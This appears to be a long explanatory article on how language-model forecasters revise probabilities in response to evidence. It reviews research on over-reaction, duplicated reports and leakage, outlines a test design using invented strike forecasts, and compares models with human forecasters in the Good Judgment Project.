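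Of the 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning, 51 had positive scores. The average was 0.037 on forecasting questions and 0.103 on the forum debates. A score of 0.037 means that, at each step of reasoning, forecasts that start at 0.8 move up by about 0.02 more than forecasts that start at 0.2, and this effect can build up over many steps. Debate seemed to prevent the effect on forecasting questions, where 12 of 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

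These scores don't show that models ignore evidence. A forecaster who never revises gets a Martingale Score of zero, so the score, like the movement test, can't detect this failure. A forecaster who moves half as far as the evidence warrants also scores close to zero, because upward and downward revisions shrink in proportion. In terms of Grether's equation, the score detects a wrong weight on the prior but not on the evidence. He et al. also studied only the models' own reasoning and supplied no new evidence partway through.

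Some of the positive scores may reflect a change in the model's tone rather than in its forecast. If models open cautiously and state their view more plainly at the end, a judge could read the opening as closer to 0.5 than the model's actual starting point. The forecast would then seem to move away from 0.5 as the model reasoned. But He and colleagues found that forecasting set-ups with scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores, which a change of tone alone would not explain.

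Models can become more convinced of an opinion when they reason alone, but they seem to give it up too readily when they receive outside data. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models chose batches of experiments, saw the results and chose again. A second model read their reasoning to estimate how likely they thought each option was to be part of the best combination. Every model overreacted to the results on every data set. Most of the error came at the first update, which appeared to replace most of what the model had believed before. Later updates were closer to correct.

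### The same forecast held with different firmness

Two forecasters who give the same probability may have good reason to respond differently to the same new evidence. Suppose one has seen a coin land heads once in two tosses, and the other has seen 20 heads in 40. If they know nothing else about the coin, both should give heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss. If it lands heads, the first should move to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51.

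In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used coin tosses to measure this firmness in nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They gave each model 64 tosses, either as a *record* that listed every result or as a *summary* that gave the number of heads and tails. They then added 16 tosses with a different share of heads and used the change in the model's estimate to calculate how many tosses it was counting the old evidence as. The correct number is 64 in both cases.

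The models gave a record as much weight as 20 to 53 tosses, and a summary as much as 9 to 151. The table shows what these weights imply if the first 64 tosses were 75% heads and the next 16 were 25% heads.

| Evidence the model read | Tosses it counted for | Estimate after 16 more tosses | Size of revision compared with the correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either form, weighed correctly | 64 | 0.65 | 1 |
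| Record, lowest result | 20 | 0.53 | 2.2 |
| Record, highest result | 53 | 0.63 | 1.2 |
| Summary, lowest result | 9 | 0.43 | 3.2 |
| Summary, highest result | 151 | 0.70 | 0.5 |

A single model can overweight new evidence in one case and underweight it in another. When Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B how many heads to expect in the next 100 coin tosses, it treated a record of earlier tosses as worth 38 tosses and a summary of the same tosses as worth 151. It therefore over-reacted to new tosses after reading the record and under-reacted after reading the summary. The largest model instead gave more weight to the record, treating it as worth 20 tosses and the summary as worth 9. When they asked that model for the probability of heads on the next toss, it treated the record as worth 27 tosses and the summary as worth 25.

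The format of the new evidence also mattered. When the text gave the results of 16 more tosses as a count, several models changed their estimates about twice as much as when it listed each result.

Li and colleagues suggest that these models keep no running tally of how much evidence they have seen, and instead work it out from the text each time they answer. One result strongly supports this. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts and added the new ones. In either form, 64 tosses then carried the weight of 58 to 67 tosses. If a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong total.

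Among newer commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 treated both the record and a summary of it as worth about 64 tosses. Claude's reasoning can't be switched off, so its result may be the same effect of reasoning. GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight it gave the record.

The problem probably extends to forecasting, although questions about the news don't have exact answers as questions about a coin do. Many AI forecasters discard the pages they have read and keep only a probability and some notes. A note that gives a 0.3 chance of a strike doesn't show whether the figure rests on one rumour or thirty reports. The next story should move the figure much further if it rests on one rumour.

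### When news moves a forecast too far

Karkar and Chopra read the reasoning of models that had made worse forecasts after receiving news, and described three kinds of error.

The first is *recency bias*, giving recent news too much weight. For example, a model was asked whether the S&P 500 stock index would be above 6,050 on June 13, 2025. Without news, it put the probability at 0.34, reasoning that the index was near 6,000 and seldom broke through such levels quickly. With headlines about the index "flirting with 6000" and analysts raising their targets, it put the probability at 0.54, changing its answer from no to yes. The index was not above 6,050 that day. The headlines added little new information, since the model had already assumed that the index was near 6,000.

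The second, *rumour anchoring*, means treating speculation as if it were a decision. A model gave a 15% chance that US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. After reading that they were "likely" to rise that far, it raised its forecast to 65%. That increase is right only if such headlines are about ten times as common when a rise of this kind follows as when it doesn't. Governments often discuss measures that they don't adopt by a given date, so the true ratio was probably much lower.

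In the third, *definition drift*, the model responds to news about a different subject. One model correctly expected applications for an academic programme called MATS to open in March. Its search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model changed its answer to no. Those articles had a likelihood ratio of 1 because they were irrelevant to the question.

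Karkar and Chopra chose these cases as illustrations and did not count how common each error was. Across their four models, news barely changed the overall share of correct yes-or-no answers, which went from 64% to 62%. But it added 12 percentage points in finance and took away 14 in entertainment. (The answers are safer to use here than the probabilities. GPT-4.1 got 88% of geopolitics questions right without news yet had a Brier score of 0.40, which is impossible if its probabilities matched its answers.)

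*The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) measured how ordinary news affected forecasts on 500 resolved questions from ForecastBench. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters had a Brier score of 0.159 when given only the question. Its score worsened to 0.250 when it could also draw on an archive of 17.4 million articles, all collected before the forecast date.

Only 15% of the events happened, but the model's average forecast rose from 0.33 without news to 0.49 with it. The Brier score includes the square of the gap between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. That part grew from 0.032 to 0.116, which accounts for about nine tenths of the worsening in the score. The articles did contain useful information, since they slightly improved the model's ability to rank events that happened above those that didn't, but they also made almost every event seem more likely.

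The average forecast rose with the number of articles, from 0.20 when none passed the relevance filter to 0.46 when three to five did. Newspapers may write more about events that are likely to happen, so Lu and Zhang tested the effect of the amount of text separately by adding five balanced articles to each question. This raised the average forecast by 0.036. Individual forecasts differed by 0.06 on average when the model was run twice on the same input, but these differences go both ways and largely cancel over 500 questions. Balanced text therefore seems to raise this model's forecasts, though by much less than the 0.26 gap between questions with three to five articles and those with none.

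The model's forecasts also did not depend on who had published an article. In tests with one-sided articles, the average forecast moved by 0.21 whether the label named a major news agency, an obscure site or one of the outlets most common in the archive. The system summarised articles before forecasting, so the summaries may have left out the publisher's name.

Two changes reduced the harm from adding news. Instructions to consider base rates, combined with a stricter relevance filter, brought the Brier score to 0.184. Forecasting from one article at a time and taking the median brought it to 0.222. Both scores were still worse than the 0.159 the model achieved without news.

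### Do the strongest models still over-react?

News rarely hurts current models' forecasts this much. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight recent models on 287 questions, and search improved every model's Brier score. GPT-6 Astra's improved from about 0.209 to 0.173. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) compared ten models with and without web search at different stages of a market's life. Search helped every model overall but hurt in 12% of those comparisons.

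Wang and colleagues also averaged the models' scores on each question and compared them with 0.25, the score a constant forecast of 0.5 would get. Search moved 41 questions from worse than 0.25 to better, and 11 from better to worse. Another 76 were worse than 0.25 both with and without search. Some of the 11 may have worsened despite good reasoning, since even the port forecaster who updates perfectly gets a worse score 34% of the time.

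The reasoning behind some of these failures resembles what Karkar and Chopra saw in older models. Several models trusted a specific launch date passed around on social media over a newer official statement. On another question, they applied one commemorative coin's production schedule to a different coin. On a third, they treated the few dissenting views as remote possibilities when every published forecast overestimated a film's opening weekend. The last error is more forgivable because a forecaster who follows a well-informed consensus will usually do well.

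A biology test gives the best measure so far of how much frontier models change their forecasts in response to evidence. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models a hypothesis, such as that a certain drug raises the activity of a certain gene in a type of cancer cell. They then revealed up to 16 results from related experiments, one at a time, and after each the model stated the probability that the hypothesis was true. A held-out experiment determined whether it was.

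Nobody knows the likelihood ratio of each result, so Igoe and colleagues used the outcomes to judge whether models' updates were the right size. If a model is right to double its odds on a group of hypotheses, they should turn out true at twice the odds of hypotheses that started at the same probability and were not updated. The researchers summarised this as a slope, which is 1 when updates are the right size and below 1 when they are too large. The slope was below 1 for every model they tested, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. It was lowest, at 0.13, for a Qwen model that answered without reasoning, whose updates were about eight times too large on the log-odds scale.

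Noise may explain some of this, as Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that it exaggerates over-reaction in their test, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. They trained one version of the Qwen model to give the same number every time for the same input, and its slope was still only 0.41, even though it had the best Brier score in the study.

The two frontier models also started from a poor prior. Half of the hypotheses were true, but the models' probabilities were too low on average. Both could rank likely hypotheses above unlikely ones, but neither had a significantly better Brier score than a constant forecast of 0.5. They responded too strongly to each piece of supporting evidence, yet someone who saw only their low final forecasts for true hypotheses might have concluded that they had ignored it.

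### What tips a model one way or the other?

Larger models interpret evidence better, but they don't reliably give it the right weight. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models followed Bayes' rule more closely, but that all the models updated less than the rule required. The paper suggests that its unusual evidence texts may have caused this shortfall. In the coin experiments, models with 397 billion parameters came no closer than models with 8 billion to giving 64 tosses the correct weight.

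The answer format can completely hide a forecaster's response to evidence. *Hearsay or Fact?* gave models an everyday statement and then one sentence that made it more or less likely. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but less so if there is a water festival nearby. In all 15 set-ups, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, forecasts moved in the right direction by an average of 16 to 29 percentage points. But a model that has already answered 100% can't go higher, however good the new evidence is. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one reduced the share of answers at exactly 0 or 100% by 7 to 39 percentage points. This left more room to move, but in most set-ups the average movement got smaller. Nobody knows how far the sentences should have moved the forecasts, so these results can't show which format was better.

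In the same experiment, models could respond to hints about a source. In 13 of the 15 set-ups, their forecasts moved 2 to 9 points less when a fact was introduced with "Someone said that" than when it was stated plainly. In several set-ups, the phrase also made forecasts move in the wrong direction more often, so the smaller shifts weren't just a sensible discount. Together with the launch date from social media, this suggests that models respond more reliably to a claim's wording than to its origin. None of these studies varied how vivid or specific a story was while keeping its likelihood ratio fixed, so the effect of vividness itself is still unknown.

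More text tends to make models' updates less orderly. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models playing games roughly followed Bayes' rule at first, but less closely as the interaction went on. The extra headlines in EvolveCast and the balanced articles in Lu and Zhang's control pushed forecasts up without good reason.

How firmly a model holds a prior depends partly on how the prior is presented. Li and colleagues told some models to assume a given probability of heads. After 16 contrary tosses, no model changed its estimate of the number of heads in 100 tosses. When the same probability came as a report from a source, most models revised it, though some gave the report as much weight as 11 tosses and others up to 288. An instruction to assume a base rate of 10% could therefore make an AI forecaster ignore good evidence, while the same figure in a news article might barely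 limit how far it updates.

### Is this the human pattern?

In the coin experiments, the smaller models overweighted weak evidence and often underweighted strong evidence, somewhat as people do. They gave a summary roughly the same weight whether it reported 8 tosses or 64, which is too much for 8 and often too little for 64. The larger models gave more weight to larger samples, but two of them gave well over the correct weight.

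People responded less to information in awkward formats, such as the inflation graphs. Changing the format can make models respond either more or less, so a fixed adjustment can't correct for the effect.

People and models also need different remedies. People in the poker chip experiments inferred too little even though they knew the counts, whereas models that wrote down the counts weighed them almost correctly. People seem to have trouble turning the count into a probability, while models more often fail to use a count they could handle well.

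A professional's reasons for keeping a published number don't apply to the model in EvolveCast either, because it couldn't see its earlier rating and so had nothing to defend. If it gave the same rating twice, the more likely causes are that the scale was coarse, the headline added little, or the model failed to connect the headline with the question.

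## How can one test whether an AI forecaster gives evidence the right weight?

An AI forecaster may change its answer after reading an article because of the facts in the article, because any added text would have changed the answer, or because its answers vary even when the prompt stays the same. To tell these causes apart, a tester can ask the model several versions of the same question that differ in only one respect. Each version should be asked in a separate conversation so that the model can't see its earlier answers.

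Asking the model how it used the article would be easier but unreliable. When Sarfati and colleagues removed single articles from a forecasting model's input, the forecast clearly moved in 460 cases, but in 107 of these the model's written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) reports that models adopted suggested answers to logic puzzles 93 to 100% of the time, even after correctly rejecting the same answers when asked to check them.

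### Working out evidence sensitivity

In the port example, the prior is 0.30 and the union hall report has a likelihood ratio of 2, so the correct answer is 0.46. Suppose one model says 0.35 after reading the report and another says 0.70. In log-odds, 0.30 is −0.847, 0.35 is −0.619 and 0.70 is 0.847. The logarithm of 2 is 0.693, so the evidence sensitivities are

(−0.619 + 0.847) / 0.693 = 0.33

(0.847 + 0.847) / 0.693 = 2.4

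The first model used a third of the evidence in the report. The second treated one report as nearly two and a half.

These figures are correct only if both models started at 0.30. A model that would have forecast 0.20 without the report should move to 0.33, so an answer of 0.35 would give it a sensitivity of 1.1. The tester therefore has to state the prior in the question or first ask for a forecast without the report.

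The table lists the versions of the port question that a full test would use.

| What the model reads besides the question | Correct forecast | What a different answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, several times over | 0.30 | Answers vary at random |
| A neutral text | 0.30 | Any added text moves the forecast |
| The union hall report | 0.46 | The evidence gets the wrong weight |
| The report and a reprint of it | 0.46 | Copies count as new evidence |
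| The report and an independent second report | 0.63 | Real confirmation gets the wrong weight |
| An equally strong report against a strike | 0.18 | The forecast drifts towards one answer |
| The two opposing reports, in either order | 0.30 | Position affects the weight |

### Repeats and neutral texts

Repeating the question with nothing added measures the noise floor, or how much forecasts change without new information. It was 0.06 for the small model that Lu and Zhang tested, and 12% of that model's forecasts flipped on a second run. In *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), models that read a fake news article reversed 82% of their stock forecasts that had opposed it. But about 17% of such forecasts also reversed when the researchers reran the system without the article.

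Answers are steadier on other tasks. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) asked a model for three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses, and differences between the responses accounted for about 96% of the variance in the forecasts. That figure also depends on how much the responses differed, so it isn't directly comparable with 0.06. Testers need to measure the noise floor for their own model and questions.

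Noise in a model's answers can greatly distort its calculated sensitivity. If the answers vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, the sensitivity calculated from one answer before the union hall report and one after it has a standard deviation of about 0.45. A model that responds perfectly could easily appear to have a sensitivity of 0.6 or 1.4. Averaging ten answers before the report and ten after it cuts the standard deviation of the calculated sensitivity to 0.14.

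A neutral text serves as a placebo. It should match the real report in length, style and subject but have a likelihood ratio of 1, like an article about the union's brick headquarters. The prior should not be 0.5, because a model that resets to 0.5 after irrelevant text, as many people did in the theft experiment, would then appear to ignore the text. Lu and Zhang subtracted the effect of their balanced articles from that of one-sided ones. *One Fabrication Is Enough* instead used a genuine article that the system had not retrieved, in the fake one's position. This is a weaker placebo, since a genuine article may contain real evidence.

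### Copies and confirmations

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found a near-copy from another outlet for 19% of 200,000 English-language news articles. The study also tested how models respond to copies, using 80 false claims about invented people so that the models could not already know the answers. When one report of a claim became three identical reports from different outlets, the share of claims accepted rose from 6% to 71% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and from 21% to 90% for Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter phi4.

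Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of the claims after one report and 76% after three copies, a difference that could be due to chance. It accepted none when the copies came with a note that they were from a single wire story. After three differently worded reports, it accepted every claim, and it still accepted 36% when the reports came with a note that they were rewrites of one story. A duplicate test should therefore include a paraphrase as well as an exact copy.

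A prompt that contains two identical reports must make clear whether the second is a copy of the first or independent of it. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no fixed rule can give the right answer in both cases if the forecaster can't tell them apart. Testing both cases also catches a model that handles copies correctly only because it ignores everything after the first report.

Testers who use real news can't rely on software to find copied articles. The program that Metales and colleagues used linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the 600 articles that language models had reworded.

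### Reversed evidence and changed order

A model that raises its forecast after reading any article will seem to respond to the evidence if every article supports the event. *Hearsay or Fact?* avoids this problem by averaging the rise after a strengthening sentence and the fall after a weakening one. The starting forecast cancels out, leaving half the difference between the two final forecasts.

When the two reports are equally strong, log-odds can separate a model's response to evidence from its drift towards one answer:

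sensitivity = (change after supporting report − change after opposing report) / (2 × log likelihood ratio)

drift = (change after supporting report + change after opposing report) / 2

Suppose a model goes from 0.30 to 0.55 after the union hall report and from 0.30 to 0.27 after the opposing report. Its log-odds rise by 1.05 and fall by 0.15, respectively. The first report alone would give a sensitivity of 1.5, which looks like over-reaction. Together, the reports give a sensitivity of 0.86 and an upward drift of 0.45 in log-odds. The model slightly under-reacts to evidence, and its main fault is that reading any text pushes its forecast of a strike upward. If this explanation is right, a neutral text should also move the forecast from 0.30 to about 0.40.

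One can show a model two pieces of evidence separately, then together, and check whether their joint effect matches their separate effects combined. Igoe and colleagues did this with matched pairs of supporting and opposing biology results. When a Qwen model answered without reasoning, its odds after reading both results differed by a factor of 5.7 from the odds implied by the separate effects. Even the trained version with the best Brier score in the study was off by a factor of 2.6. It also gave extra weight to the evidence it read first, which shifted the odds by a factor of about 1.3.

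Changing the order of the evidence can show whether order matters for a particular model. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) reports a test with 3,059 factual questions, each accompanied by 3 to 60 pieces of evidence in no natural order. Averaging over several orders improved one small model's log loss by 0.104 per token (a word or piece of a word) and another's by only 0.010. News does have a natural order, because a later report may correct an earlier one, so testers should keep the date on each article and change only its position in the prompt.

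### Tasks with a known likelihood ratio

Researchers can construct cases in which they know exactly how far a forecast should move. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) created 2,976 cases, each with a hidden yes-or-no answer and two sources that each give three reports. Each report is right 65% of the time, so its likelihood ratio is 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. The prompt gives this figure, the prior and how closely errors in reports from the same source are related.

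These cases fall between exact copies and fully independent reports. The table shows how much evidence three agreeing reports from one source provide, and the correct forecast for someone who starts at 0.50 and sees only that source.

| Correlation between the reports' errors | Number of independent reports they are worth | Correct forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
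| 1 | 1 | 0.65 |

Testers should compare a model's answers with the correct probability, not with a rule, because a model that follows a sensible-sounding rule can still be wrong. Shao and colleagues told models to count each source only once. When the reports' errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this rule in all 744 cases, which increased their average squared distance from the correct probability by 0.044. GPT-6 Luna followed it in only 165 cases, yet its average squared distance fell by 0.014.

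The cases should use several priors, to separate the two weights in Grether's equation. Shao and colleagues, for example, used priors of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. Kawada and Kellis found that nine models gave their own initial views only 0.20 to 0.65 of the correct weight when they were shown a suggested answer to an arithmetic problem.

A model that passes these tests can apply Bayes' rule to numbers in a prompt, but may still misestimate the strength of a real news story, which comes without stated likelihoods. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* calculates likelihood ratios from the probabilities the models themselves assign to each piece of evidence. The ten models in its main table updated between 0.30 and 0.48 times as far as those ratios required. This method tests only whether a model is consistent with itself, so a model with badly mistaken likelihoods could still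 get a perfect score of 1.

### Evidence ladders on real questions

Another approach is an evidence ladder, which asks a model the same question about a real event several times, with more evidence each time, to see whether its forecasts get closer to what happened. Jenkins and Cardei (2026) show in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* that the results can easily mislead.

Jenkins and Cardei took 40 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Manifold and put them to seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7. All the questions closed after the models' training data ended. The researchers tested each model at four levels of information. The first level gave only the question, the second gave neutral background, the third gave a short summary of the evidence, and the fourth gave further facts and an analysis. Each model forecast three times at every level, and the researchers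 averaged its answers.

A language model wrote the ladders. It wrote one set knowing how each question had turned out, with instructions not to give the answer away, and another set without knowing. The table shows the average probability that the seven models gave to what actually happened.

| | Question only | Full ladder | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder knew the outcome | 0.521 | 0.687 | 0.166 |
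| Builder did not know | 0.519 | 0.566 | 0.047 |

More than 70% of the apparent response to evidence disappeared when the builder didn't know the outcome. One explanation is that hindsight led the builder to choose and strengthen evidence for the correct side, in which case the 0.69 exaggerates how well the models use evidence. A check for obvious giveaways, such as late dates or phrases that imply hindsight, found them only 1.67% of the time, but a summary can favour one side without them.

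The other explanation is that the builder without the answers wrote weaker ladders, perhaps because the decisive facts came out shortly before the questions closed. If so, the 0.57 understates how well the models would use good evidence. The size of the rise depends on who built the ladder as well as on the models, and Jenkins and Cardei can't say how much each explanation contributes, because the two sets of ladders contained different evidence. Giving both builders the same dated documents to choose from would help to separate the two explanations.

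Even the smaller rise doesn't show that the models under-reacted. A port forecaster who responds perfectly both when the union hall report appears and when it doesn't raises the probability they give the true outcome by 0.057 on average, from 0.580 to 0.637. A rise of 0.047 could therefore come from using slightly weaker evidence very well or much stronger evidence poorly.

Comparing models on a ladder raises a further problem, because a model that starts nearer the truth has less room to move. Jenkins and Cardei summarise each ladder by its *slope*, the rise per level along the straight line that best fits the forecasts. If *a*₀ to *a*₃ are the probabilities given to the true outcome at the four levels, then

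slope = (−1.5*a*₀ − 0.5*a*₁ + 0.5*a*₂ + 1.5*a*₃) / 5

For a model that never moves away from the truth, the slope is steepest if the forecast stays at *a*₀ for two levels and then jumps to 1. This gives the bound

slope ≤ 0.4 × (1 − *a*₀)

A model that starts at 0.5 can have a slope of up to 0.20, but one that starts at 0.9 can only reach a slope of 0.04. Ranking models by slope could therefore favour those that started with worse forecasts.

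Jenkins and Cardei correct for this by dividing each slope by its maximum. With the first set of ladders, Claude Sonnet 4.6 started at 0.523 and had a slope of 0.079, which was 41% of its maximum of 0.191. The seven models averaged 34% with those ladders, but only 8.5% when the builder didn't know the outcomes.

They also tested whether early movement towards the truth predicts a better final Brier score. With the second set of ladders, an extra rise of 0.1 per level over the first three levels went with a final score about 0.05 better. After adjusting for the starting score, the difference was about 0.17. Part of this association arises because a forecast that has moved towards the truth by the third level usually stays there at the fourth.

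The bound mattered little for comparing these seven models, because they all started between 0.50 and 0.58 and none came close to its maximum. The bigger obstacle was the small number of questions. Differences between questions accounted for 85% of the variation in final Brier scores, and differences between models for 0.5%. With the second set of ladders, no measure based on slope could reliably rank the models.

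### What should testers compare a revision with?

When the evidence is real news, testers need another standard for how far a forecast should have moved, and each available standard can miss a serious fault.

| Standard | Main advantage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Revision by a human crowd | Works on real news before the outcome is known | The crowd may have read other news or shared an error |
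| Change in a market price | Traders lose money if they are wrong | The price may reflect facts the model never saw |
| Final outcome | Doesn't depend on anyone's opinion | Luck hides differences unless there are many questions |
| Known likelihood ratio | Gives the exact answer in every case | Doesn't test whether the model can judge real news |
| Consistency over time | Needs no outcomes | A forecaster who ignores all evidence passes |

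The first two standards are most useful when the model and the people have seen the same information. The crowd in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* had not seen the same information as the models, and neither had the traders whose prices Tao and colleagues used. Tao and colleagues did hide any page that showed the market price, because a model that copied the price would seem to have weighed the evidence well.

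Testers can use outcomes to tell whether revisions are generally too large or too small if they group many revisions together, as Igoe and colleagues did, but they can't tell from outcomes whether one particular revision was right.

Tests of consistency over time, such as the Martingale Score of He and colleagues, can use questions that haven't closed yet. By asking each question repeatedly, testers can estimate how much random variation adds to the measured movement and subtract it. They can also check whether forecasts made at the same time are consistent with each other. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gives examples of inconsistent forecasts. In separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbass by the end of October 2026 and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. It also gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would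 win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that someone else would. The second pair adds up to 105%, which is close enough to 100% that the excess could be noise. These checks don't establish accuracy, since consistent forecasts can still all be wrong.

The best approach is to test the forecaster against both known likelihood ratios and actual outcomes. Known likelihood ratios can reveal small errors in weighing evidence but only in artificial cases, while outcomes cover real cases but can reveal only large errors.

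### When later information leaks into a test

Waiting for outcomes can take months, so researchers often use questions that have already closed and try to hide everything published after a chosen date from the model. But the model may have learned the outcome in training, in which case its first forecast will already be near the truth and it will seem to under-react to evidence. An article it is given may also reveal the outcome, and then the model will change its forecast sharply and seem very good at using news.

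Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give examples of date-limited searches that leak later information. A search limited to January to September 2024 returned a page about a Nobel Peace Prize winner announced that October, because the page carried a January date. Search engines also rank old pages using what people care about now. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently showed the city's virology institute, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

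The choice of questions can also give away the answer. Suppose a researcher in 2025 tests a model on a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known in 2025 only if it was "no". Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions whose answers could be known by the time of the test, whatever they turned out to be.

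The stated end of a model's training data is also unreliable. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after that date, or using only events after the model's release. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) estimates the distortion by comparing a model's errors on questions that closed before and after its training data ended, adjusting for question difficulty. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) looks for signs of hindsight by comparing economic forecasts made with real and false dates in the prompt.

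Storing search results while a question is open prevents leaks through articles, because the stored results can't contain later information. Sorting old pages by date would not have worked as well for Tao and colleagues, since only 37% of their stored documents had a date, and 7% of those dates were later than the day the researchers retrieved the document.

With frozen results, a tester can also give every model the same articles, then remove, copy or reorder them. A newer model may still have learned the outcome in training, so Tao and colleagues evaluate each model only on questions collected after its release.

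### A minimal test

A small team could run a useful test in about two months. For the first part, the team would write 30 invented cases like the port strike, each stating the prior and how often each report appears with and without the event. Priors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8 and likelihood ratios between 1.5 and 3 would leave room for the forecast to move in both directions. The team would then give the model each case in every version from the table of port questions, including both orders of the opposing reports. With eight versions per case and ten repeats of each, this would produce 2,400 answers.

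The tester converts the answers to log-odds, averages the repeats, and calculates sensitivity and drift for each case. If sensitivity varies between cases with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average over 30 cases will have a margin of error of about 0.18, which is small enough to distinguish a correct response from one half or twice as large. To halve the margin, the tester would need about four times as many cases. Extra repeats would help much less.

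The second part uses 200 real questions that close within two months, each about a different event. On the first day, the tester saves the search results for each question. The tester then asks the model for five forecasts with the saved articles and five without them, which gives 2,000 answers. For 50 of the questions, the tester also asks for five forecasts on each of three more versions: the question with only a neutral article, the saved articles with one of them repeated, and the saved articles in reverse order. These add 750 answers. Nobody knows the outcomes yet, so hindsight can't influence the choice of neutral articles.

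With five repeats and a noise floor of 0.05, a model that ignores the articles will appear to move by about 0.025 on average. Movement well above that shows the articles affect its forecasts. A test with 200 closed questions has about an 80% chance of detecting the gain in accuracy from evidence as strong as the union hall report, if the model uses it perfectly. Weaker evidence would need a longer test.

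Shao and colleagues spent only $99.45 to test four models on their 2,976 invented cases. Real questions cost more because the model has to read whole articles.

A model may handle the invented cases well but barely change its forecasts on the real questions. This may be because it underestimates the strength of the news or because the saved articles contain little evidence. To find out which, two people who haven't seen the model's forecasts can estimate the likelihood ratio of the articles for the 50 questions with extra versions. If they agree that some articles are strong evidence and the model's forecasts still don't change, the problem is in how the model assesses the articles. If they find almost nothing diagnostic, the article search needs fixing first.

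## Can forecasters be taught to weigh evidence better?

Training, teamwork and selection have all made human forecasts more accurate, and new procedures and further training have done the same for language models. These gains need not come from better use of evidence, because a forecaster can also improve by making fewer random errors or by correcting a habit of forecasting too high.

### Where do people's gains come from?

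Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, separate these sources of error with their BIN model. In the model, an event happens if the total of all the signals that bear on it, past and future, is above zero. A forecaster sees only some of the signals and arrives at their own total. *Bias* is the average difference between the two totals over many events. *Information* is their covariance, or how far they vary together. *Noise* is the rest of the variation in the forecaster's total, which is unrelated to the outcome.

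Suppose someone tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters estimate the chance of two heads. A forecaster who knows neither result says 0.25, for an expected Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). A forecaster who learns the first result says 0.5 after heads and 0 after tails, which improves the expected score to 0.125. A third forecaster also learns the first result but mistakes an unrelated toss for the second toss, and so says 1 if both show heads and 0 otherwise. The noise from the unrelated toss worsens this forecaster's expected score to 0.25, which is worse than the score of the forecaster who knew neither result.

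Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the Good Judgment Project, which collected forecasts from thousands of people in a tournament run by the US intelligence community from 2011 to 2015. The project randomly assigned people to get either a probability tutorial or no training, and to work alone or in teams. At the end of each year, it designated the top 2% of forecasters as superforecasters and put them in teams together. The main analysis compares the groups' forecasts 30 days before each question closed.

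Less noise was the largest source of improvement in all three cases, ahead of more information and less bias. This is surprising for the tutorial because it warned people about biases such as overconfidence and base-rate neglect. Among people working alone, it reduced the estimated bias only from 0.46 to 0.45. Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy*, a blog post about the study, reports that training reduced noise a little and teamwork reduced it a lot. Teamwork also increased the information in forecasts made shortly before the answer was known and reduced bias in earlier ones.

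To test their method, Satopää and colleagues simulated forecasters who resemble the untrained individuals, with a bias of 0.5, information of 0.2 and noise of 1, on events that happen 21% of the time. By their formula, these forecasters have an expected Brier score of 0.274. Halving the noise would improve the score to 0.239, while doubling the information would improve it only to 0.261.

Noise in this model includes some errors in weighing evidence. Suppose a forecaster with information of 0.2 and no noise starts treating every genuine signal as twice as strong as it is. The covariance doubles to 0.4 and the variance quadruples to 0.8, so the model's estimates become 0.4 for information and 0.4 for noise. A fall in noise could therefore mean that people over-react less, ignore more irrelevant news, or turn vague hunches into numbers more consistently. The model can't distinguish these explanations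 because it uses people's forecasts on a given date, not their revisions.

### Do small steps make people accurate?

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied revisions in *Small steps to accuracy*, using more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions from the same tournament. They measured how often people revised, by how much, and how often they re-entered the same forecast. For example, someone who says 25%, confirms it, moves to 45% and then drops to 9% has an average revision of 28 percentage points and has confirmed one forecast in four.

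The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small revisions. Less skilled forecasters tended to confirm their first judgment or to make a few large changes. Frequent revisers looked at more information and improved their forecasts while a question was open. Those who made small revisions, however, owed their advantage to better first forecasts.

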